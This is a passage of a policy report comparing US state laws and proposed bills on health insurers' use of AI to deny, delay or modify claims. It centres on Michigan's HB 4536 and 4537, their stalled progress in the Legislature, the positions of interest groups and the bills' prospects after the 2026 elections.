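| California SB 1120 | Licensed professional decides medical necessity | In written policies, available to the public on request | Yes | Yes, and covers other software | Administrative penalty for each failure; willful violations by some plans are crimes | 1 January 2025 |
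| Nebraska LB 77 | Physician or clinical peer; AI can't be the sole basis | To the state, providers, enrollees and the public | Yes, at any time | None | None specific | Signed 4 June 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | An automated system can't make a denial, even partly | None on AI use | Yes, at any time | Yes, and covers some other algorithms | None specific | 1 September 2025, for plans issued or renewed from 2026 |
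| Maryland HB 820 | Software can't deny, delay or modify care | Quarterly reports to the regulator | Yes | Yes, and covers other software | None specific | 1 October 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical director reviews each medical denial | None on AI use | None | None needed | None specific | After 30 June 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4536 | None required; AI-based denials, changes and delays banned | None | None | None | General fines, up to $50,000 per order | Not enacted |
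| Michigan HB 4537 | Same as HB 4536, for Medicaid | None | None | None | Default misdemeanor penalty | Not enacted |

Of the enacted laws, Maryland's is the closest to the Michigan bills. Both use the verbs deny, delay and modify, and neither ban is limited to medical necessity. But Maryland restricts what a tool may do, while Michigan would restrict what an insurer may do after a review that used a tool. If a physician reads a model's recommendation, checks the records and refuses the woman's scan, the refusal is probably lawful in Maryland but would be unlawful in Michigan on the broad reading of the bills.

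The two also cover different stages of care. Maryland's ban applies to "health care services", which plainly includes a request for a scan the patient hasn't had yet, while Michigan's "claim" probably doesn't. Using Maryland's wording in Michigan would therefore cover prior authorization, but legislators might need to add claims back in.

An even closer match is the Arizona House's version of House Bill 2175, which the final act did not adopt. Under that version, AI "may not be used to deny a claim or a prior authorization" for any reason involving medical judgment. This would have covered both stages while still letting software reject duplicate bills. The House version would also have made it unprofessional conduct for a health care provider to deny a claim without reviewing it individually, so a physician who signed denials in bulk could have faced discipline.

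Arizona and Texas each considered a broad restriction and enacted a narrower one. The texts contain no explanation for this, but the changes let insurers use software more freely while keeping a human responsible for denials. Michigan's bills have no comparable exceptions, and they are the only measures in the table that neither require a human decision nor give the regulator any new information.

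### Illinois and the laws of 2026

Illinois's House Bill 2472, Georgia's Senate Bill 544 and four more laws from 2026 mostly regulate who makes a denial and what the insurer tells the state. Carroll (2025), in a presentation to state legislators, lists the Illinois law among the early ones on AI in health plans. Georgia's, signed on 5 May 2026, is the latest of the six. The details of the 2026 laws come from *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, a review by lawyers at Holland & Knight (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026).

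| Law | Limit on AI | Other requirement or permission | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 2472 | Only a clinical peer may deny care on medical grounds | A clinical peer must also decide appeals | Enacted in 2024 |
| Indiana HB 1271 | AI can't be the sole basis for downcoding a claim | A person must check claims that providers prepare with AI | 1 July 2026 |
| Alabama SB 63 | AI must consider the patient's history and circumstances | Insurers certify each year that they meet the standards | 1 October 2026 |
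| Washington SB 5395 | A qualified professional must make prior authorization denials | Insurers report how many denials AI aided | Signed 26 March 2026 |
| Utah SB 319 | A professional must use independent medical judgment | Insurers disclose their use of AI | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia SB 544 | A licensed provider must review and approve denials | AI may take part in decisions | 1 January 2027 |

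Indiana's law is the most unusual because it deals more with money than with access to care. An insurer can't rely on AI alone when deciding to pay for a cheaper service than the one billed; a health care professional must review the patient's record. Providers must also check AI-prepared claims before sending them. Rheingans's bills would not address clinics that use AI to overbill.

According to KFF, Illinois insurers can't use an "algorithmic automated process" alone to make an adverse determination on medical grounds. The term seems broad enough to include fixed rules, which makes it more useful against bulk denials than a ban that doesn't define "AI".

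Alabama relies more on insurers' assurances. Insurers must certify every year that their AI doesn't depend on group data, doesn't discriminate and is regularly checked for accuracy. A false certificate could give the state grounds to act, but an insurer with a poor test could certify a bad model in good faith. The regulator may learn more from Washington's reports, because insurers there have to count the denials that AI helped them make.

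Georgia's law is the most favorable to AI. It expressly permits insurers to automate tasks and let AI participate in decisions, as long as a licensed provider reviews and approves each denial. Read broadly, Michigan's bills would prohibit the same process whenever it ended in a denial.

Silverboard and colleagues see one principle behind the 2026 laws, that AI can't be the sole basis for denying care. That is a reasonable summary of the minimum, but individual states' laws can differ from it in important ways. For example, Utah's requirement of independent judgment gives a patient stronger grounds to challenge a denial than a ban on sole reliance does, because a physician can avoid relying solely on a model's answer by thinking about it for a few seconds, without judging the case independently.

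### Minnesota's proposed ban

In Minnesota, Alex Falconer, a Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party member, proposed a ban on using AI to deny prior authorization requests. House File 2500 would have applied to health plans offered, issued or renewed from 1 January 2027. Unlike Michigan's bills, it named prior authorization, and it didn't restrict the use of AI in claims for care already given or mention delays.

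At the February 2026 hearing, Falconer argued that insurers could use AI denials to increase their profits and cited the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which denies the allegation. Chad Fahning of the Minnesota Medical Association strongly supported the bill. According to the Minnesota House of Representatives, he told the committee that patients see prior authorization as the greatest barrier to care and that the delays can lead them to give up treatment.

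Endreson, the nonprofit insurers' representative, told legislators that hospitals, drug companies and device makers were using AI too, and that state law already required a licensed provider to make adverse determinations. A ban that applied only to the final decision would therefore have little effect on his members. That also weakens the case for Falconer's bill, because if insurers were already obeying the law, it would do little more than make clear that a program can't stand in for the provider. Nor would the bill address all the delays its supporters complained about, since patients wait for human reviewers too.

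The committee laid the bill over on 19 February for possible inclusion in a larger package. It doesn't seem to have become law in 2026, since Minnesota is absent from Silverboard and colleagues' late-May review of the year's new laws. Falconer's party has since won control of the Minnesota House, which had been tied for two years, so a new version would have better prospects in 2027.

### A model act for any state

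The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organization of state lawmakers who work on insurance, has drafted a law that states could adapt. The 17 June draft of its *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers insurance claims in general, not just health claims. The act has no legal force unless a state enacts it.

Under the draft, only a "qualified human professional" could deny all or part of a claim. That person would have to analyze the facts and the policy independently of any algorithm and check the accuracy of the software's output. The draft is more specific than Nebraska's sole-basis rule or Arizona's requirement of independent judgment. If the woman's insurer used an AI summary, the reviewer could not simply rely on it.

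The professional in NCOIL's draft wouldn't need to be a physician, only someone with legal authority to adjust or deny the claim. That makes sense for car damage claims but much less for a claim for a back scan. A state could fix this by keeping its own rule on who decides medical necessity and using NCOIL's draft for the steps that person must take.

The record-keeping provisions would be especially useful. An insurer would have to record who denied each claim, the date and time, the basis for the decision and any information an algorithm had supplied. An examiner could then see whether one physician's denials were seconds apart. The regulator would have to write detailed rules and could check compliance through examinations or other methods.

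The draft would also require every denial letter to give the claimant a contact for more information and to state that AI was not the sole basis for the denial. The contact could help, but the statement probably wouldn't, because it would appear in every letter whether the insurer had relied heavily on AI or not used it at all.

### Have the laws worked?

California has had the most time to enforce its law, but there is no public sign that either of its regulators has penalized an insurer for breaking the AI provisions. The Department of Managed Health Care must check compliance during its regular onsite surveys of health plans and discuss it in the resulting reports. Those reports could reveal problems that never led to a penalty.

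The other regulator, the California Department of Insurance, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* in May 2025. The guidance mostly restates the law. It adds that federal rules against discrimination in health programs also apply to utilization review software, so insurers covered by those rules must keep looking for bias in their tools and reduce it. It doesn't explain how thoroughly a physician must check a tool's recommendation, which is what an insurer would most need to know.

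Nobody appears to have published a comparison of wrongful denials in California before and after the law. Such a comparison might show little change even if insurers comply, because California already allowed only licensed professionals to deny claims on medical grounds. The law's effect would depend on how many insurers had been letting software make those decisions anyway, or had professionals who signed denials without reading them.

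Maryland should eventually have better data because the Maryland Insurance Administration, in *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances*, tells insurers to identify whether they used AI, an algorithm or another software tool in adverse decisions. Insurers first had to use the new form for the quarterly report due on 30 January 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting*.

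The Maryland Insurance Administration's *2024 Report on the Health Care Appeals & Grievance Law* (2025) came out in December 2025 and covers 2024, before the AI reporting began. If the schedule holds, the report on 2025 will include only one quarter of AI data, and the first full year of data won't appear until about the end of 2027.

Even a full year of reports will be hard to interpret, because insurers don't have to count the requests they approved with the help of AI. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, denies 1,000 and reports that it used AI in 600 of the denials. If it used AI on 9,000 requests, it denied about 7% of those and 40% of the rest. If it used AI on 3,000, it denied 20% of those and about 6% of the rest. The report would be the same in both cases, so a reader couldn't tell whether the insurer denied requests more often when it used AI. Washington's count of AI-aided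 denials will have this problem too, unless its regulator also collects the number of AI-aided approvals.

Maryland's form may also be too broad. Its question covers any algorithm or software tool, so an insurer that uses ordinary software on every request could truthfully report software use in every denial. Regulators would need to distinguish among fixed rules, predictive models and language models to learn which tools deserve attention.

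In July 2026, nine months after Maryland's law took effect, the Maryland Hospital Association (2026) told a state workgroup that denials were still increasing significantly. Hospitals have a financial interest in the matter, and denials could rise for reasons unrelated to software, such as stricter medical criteria. Still, the complaint is a reason not to expect an AI law to reduce denials by itself. The workgroup's findings were due on 1 December 2026, a year later than first planned, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Condensed Draft Work Plan* (2026).

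In 2026, Maryland legislators added another way to investigate denials with House Bill 1563. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Summary of Insurance Laws Enacted in 2026* (2026) explains that the law clarifies the insurance commissioner's power to examine an insurer with a pattern of denying emergency department care. The commissioner can have independent reviewers check the denials at the insurer's expense. The AI reports came from the 2025 law, although Silverboard and colleagues credit House Bill 1563 with creating them.

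A separate Maryland proposal, *House Bill 1385* (2026), would have required a licensed professional to examine patients' records whenever the state audited an insurer's AI. It would also have required insurers to evaluate how their tools' decisions affected patients' health. The bill apparently failed, because it isn't among the health insurance laws in the regulator's summary. The commissioner can still use the power over emergency denials without first establishing whether an insurer used AI.

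## What has happened to the bills in the Michigan Legislature?

Neither chamber has voted on House Bills 4536 and 4537. The House has moved them from one committee to another and back. They will lapse when the two-year session ends in December 2026, unless the Legislature passes them in the session's last few weeks.

### From June 2025 to March 2026

Rheingans introduced both bills on 3 June 2025 with the same ten co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to MichiganVotes. The House sent the bills to its Committee on Communications and Technology, moved them to the Committee on Insurance on 18 September 2025, and sent them back on 19 March 2026, about two weeks after the Fox 47 report. LegiList's *HB 4536* and *HB 4537* both list the March referral as the latest action.

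The House used a discharge motion in September only to move House Bill 4536 to another committee. The transfer looks like progress in the official list of actions, which Open States reproduces, because members can also use such a motion to force a vote on a bill that a committee has ignored. The House suspended a rule, approved the motion, and placed the bill on second reading, the stage at which the full House can debate and amend it, then referred it to Insurance the same day. FastDemocracy's *HB 4537* shows the same steps for the Medicaid bill.

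The transfers don't seem to have been about health insurance in particular. On the same September day, the House moved other bills out of the Communications and Technology Committee, including one by Mark Tisdel, a Republican, and one by Mike McFall, a Democrat. LegiPlex's *Michigan House Bill HB4538* shows that Rheingans's bill on landlords' rent-setting software also changed committees in September and went back in March, so the Fox 47 report probably didn't prompt the March transfer. The action lists give no reason for either move.

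Some of the other bills got further after they moved to new committees. One, sponsored by Republican Bill Schuette, came out of its new committee with substitute text. Legislative analysts usually summarize a bill when a committee is about to take it up. They wrote summaries of Tisdel's and McFall's bills in November 2025 but had not written one for House Bill 4536 by the end of the year.

In June 2026, LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* still listed no action on House Bill 4536 after the March referral. There is no public sign of a hearing, substitute text, a vote or another referral for either bill between then and early December. Action lists don't record every committee meeting, so a committee could have discussed the bills without voting. A hearing, though, would probably have left written testimony or a news report.

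### Who decides whether a bill gets a hearing

In the Michigan House, the speaker assigns bills to committees and appoints the committees' members. In a typical one-sentence letter, printed in a September 2025 House journal, Speaker Matt Hall, a Republican, named five alternate members of the Oversight Committee (Michigan House of Representatives, 2025). Each committee's chair then decides which bills go on the agenda and can block a bill by leaving it off.

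Republicans have controlled the House for the whole session, while Democrats have controlled the Senate (Jackson, 2026, *House lawmakers consider several items during wind down to general election*). Rheingans's bills are waiting in the House, where all 11 of their sponsors are in the minority. That is probably the main reason the bills have stalled, although McFall's bill shows that a Democrat's proposal could get at least some attention.

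Rheingans's bills haven't passed their first committee, and passing it would not guarantee a vote by the full House. In February 2026 the Michigan State Medical Society testified for House Bill 5313, which would simplify doctors' licensing. The House Health Policy Committee approved that bill 15 to 0, but it then went to the House Rules Committee instead of the full House. According to the society's *2026 Mid-Year Legislative Update* (2026), it was still waiting for the Rules Committee to vote and expected a vote in the fall.

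### Matt Hall's October proposal

In October 2026, House Speaker Hall called for preventing health insurers from using AI to deny patients' claims and banning hospitals from using it for pricing, according to *Michigan House Speaker wants AI restrictions for hospital pricing* (Arney, 2026). By then Rheingans's bills had been in House committees for 16 months. Hall could have asked a committee chair to take them up, but there is no public sign that he did.

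There is also no sign that Hall's proposal became a bill. Arney gives no bill number, and the closest legislation is House Bills 6116 to 6119, a hospital cost package that Hall had announced in June. The Michigan Chamber's *Chamber in the News* (2026) describes these bills as creating a hospital cost review board and a cost reduction fund, regulating and taxing health care mergers, and restricting noncompete agreements for physicians, none of which concerns AI.

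The House could move quickly when the speaker wanted it to, as it did with the June package. Hall unveiled the bills on a Thursday, according to *Non-Profit Hospitals Get 'Cost Review' Board Under House Republican Bills* (2026), a newsletter article from the small business association SBAM. The House Government Operations Committee heard testimony on them the following Thursday.

Hall's AI proposal has no text, so it can be compared with Rheingans's bills only in outline. The biggest difference is that Hall's would also restrict hospitals. He said they should not use AI to calculate the maximum price for their services. He also complained that health care's special interests "all point the finger at each other" and said that everyone would have to give a little. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) described a similar dispute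 over AI in September. Insurers had published studies blaming providers' AI billing tools for higher costs, while the companies that make the tools blamed the billing system.

Hall's restriction on insurers also sounds narrower. He spoke of denying claims, while Rheingans's bills would also cover changing and delaying them. If a bill followed Hall's words, an insurer might still use AI to downcode a claim or hold a suspicious one. It is unclear whether Hall meant to include Medicaid.

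Neither Rheingans's bills nor Hall's reported remarks specify whether a physician could deny a claim after reading an AI summary, or whether "claims" would include requests for prior authorization, so it is unclear how much Rheingans and Hall agreed.

### Where Michigan's interest groups stand

The state's doctors, its health plans, its hospitals and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan have the most obvious stake in the bills, but none of these four groups appears to have taken a public position on them.

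The doctors' silence is the most surprising, since the Michigan State Medical Society led the coalition behind the 2022 prior authorization law. The society published its positions on key bills in *Advocating for You* at the end of 2025, and it published another list in mid-2026. Neither list includes House Bill 4536 or 4537. The society monitored 345 bills in 2025 and 237 in the first seven months of 2026, far more than it listed, so it may be following Rheingans's bills without having said so.

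The state medical society has had other priorities. Besides the licensing bill, it has spent more than a year holding off House Bill 4399, which would let nurse practitioners practice without a physician's oversight. Mukkamala appeared alongside Rheingans in the Fox 47 report as a doctor with the American Medical Association, so his appearance doesn't commit the state society.

The Michigan Association of Health Plans has come closest to opposing new rules. Its deputy director for commercial markets and communications, Brian Mills, pointed to the state insurance department's 2024 bulletin when the Lansing news service MIRS asked about AI. MIRS's *65% Of Michiganders Don't Want AI Used To Deny Insurance Claims* (2026) reports that Mills said the bulletin's controls "prioritize transparency, fairness and accountability" and that the department can investigate insurers. He added that the association's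 members use AI to keep their products affordable, as other businesses do.

Mills didn't say that the association opposed Rheingans's bills, but he implied that Michigan already had suitable rules. The bulletin's recommendations aren't binding, which weakens that argument. Mills also said that a couple of policymakers had invited the association to discuss how other states regulate AI, so insurers may have some influence over the next draft.

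Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan has not published a position on the bills either. The company has told members that AI makes no approval decisions there. If that is so, a ban on denials by software alone would affect it little. It would have much more reason to object if the ban also covered denials by physicians who had used AI in reaching their decisions.

The Michigan Health and Hospital Association has fought Hall's June package but seems to have said nothing publicly about Rheingans's bills or Hall's AI proposal. Michigan Advance's *Source of rising health costs debated* (2026) reports that the package would require hospitals to cut the total cost of insured services by 10% within 14 days and would limit later price increases to inflation. Adam Carlson, the association's senior vice president of advocacy, testified that 27 Michigan hospitals were already losing money and that the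 package would immediately cause another 27 to do so. Hospitals would probably welcome a limit on AI denials, since denials cost them money, but they might not accept Hall's limit on their prices in exchange.

The clearest support for a ban comes from a survey that Progress Michigan, a progressive nonprofit, commissioned in late June 2026. Of the 641 registered voters surveyed, 65% strongly supported banning health insurers from using AI to deny claims. The share was 69% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 58% among Republicans. The margin of error was 3.9 points for the whole sample and would be larger for each party.

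An advocacy group paid for this poll, and people may favor a ban less once they hear that it could slow approvals. Still, such a large majority among Republicans suggests that the idea isn't purely partisan. Progress Michigan's executive director, Justin Mendoza, said that people want a transparent process in which a human has "the final say". Rheingans's bills wouldn't guarantee either, so some of the 65% might prefer a different law.

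Dylan Wegela, one of the bills' co-sponsors, has also looked for Republican allies. Senator Jim Runestad, who chairs the Michigan Republican Party, hosted a rally for a one-year halt to data center construction. At the rally, Wegela suggested that tighter rules on AI could be the next cause that conservatives and progressives share.

### The end of the session

A Michigan legislative session lasts two years. Bills pending at the end of 2025 carried over into 2026 automatically, but any still pending when the Legislature adjourns for the last time in 2026 will die. To try again in 2027, Rheingans or another member would have to introduce new bills, which would get new numbers and start again in committee.

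The Legislature could in theory still pass the current bills in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the final adjournment. The House would have to bring them out of committee and approve them. The Senate would then have to hold them for at least five days before voting, as the state constitution requires of each chamber, and the governor would have to sign them. A bill can pass quickly if leaders of both parties want it, but nothing suggests that they have chosen to move these two bills.

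The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for a new version of the bills. Democrats won the House 63 to 47 and the Senate 23 to 15, according to Hermani (2026) in *Q&A*. Democrat Jocelyn Benson won the governorship. The party already held the Senate, but the bills had stalled in the House. Starting in January, Ranjeev Puri, a Democrat from Canton, will be the new House speaker, and Democrats will run the committees.

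Passing a bill takes 56 votes in the House and 20 in the Senate. Democrats could lose seven of their own members in the House and three in the Senate and still pass a bill without Republican votes, but they may want some Republican support so that the law takes effect sooner. A new law normally takes effect 90 days after the end of that year's session, so a ban passed in the spring of 2027 might not apply until early 2028. Putting it into force earlier would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 74 votes in the House and 26 in the Senate. Democrats would need at least 11 Republican representatives and three Republican senators to reach that threshold.

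Hall will have much less say over what happens next. House Republicans replaced him as their leader two days after the election (Jackson, 2026, *Michigan Dems choose leaders for new legislative majority*). They chose Tom Kunse as minority leader for the new session (CBS News, *Michigan House elects new leadership as Democrats reclaim majority*). But Hall's proposal could still help Democrats win Republican votes, since it put a Republican speaker on record against AI denials.

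Benson may be receptive to a ban. During the campaign she described meeting a woman whose father had died of a heart attack after an insurer denied his claim, and promised that the state would "take on those unfair insurance denials". Her promise covered denials in general, so she could also pursue it in other ways, such as enforcing existing law more strictly.

Democratic control doesn't make the bills a priority. Puri told Hermani that he wanted the new majority to focus on lowering costs and on the state's lagging incomes and population growth. Insurers could argue that a ban would raise premiums, an awkward objection for a party that has promised to cut costs. As of early December, neither Rheingans nor any other legislator appears to have announced a plan to reintroduce the bills.
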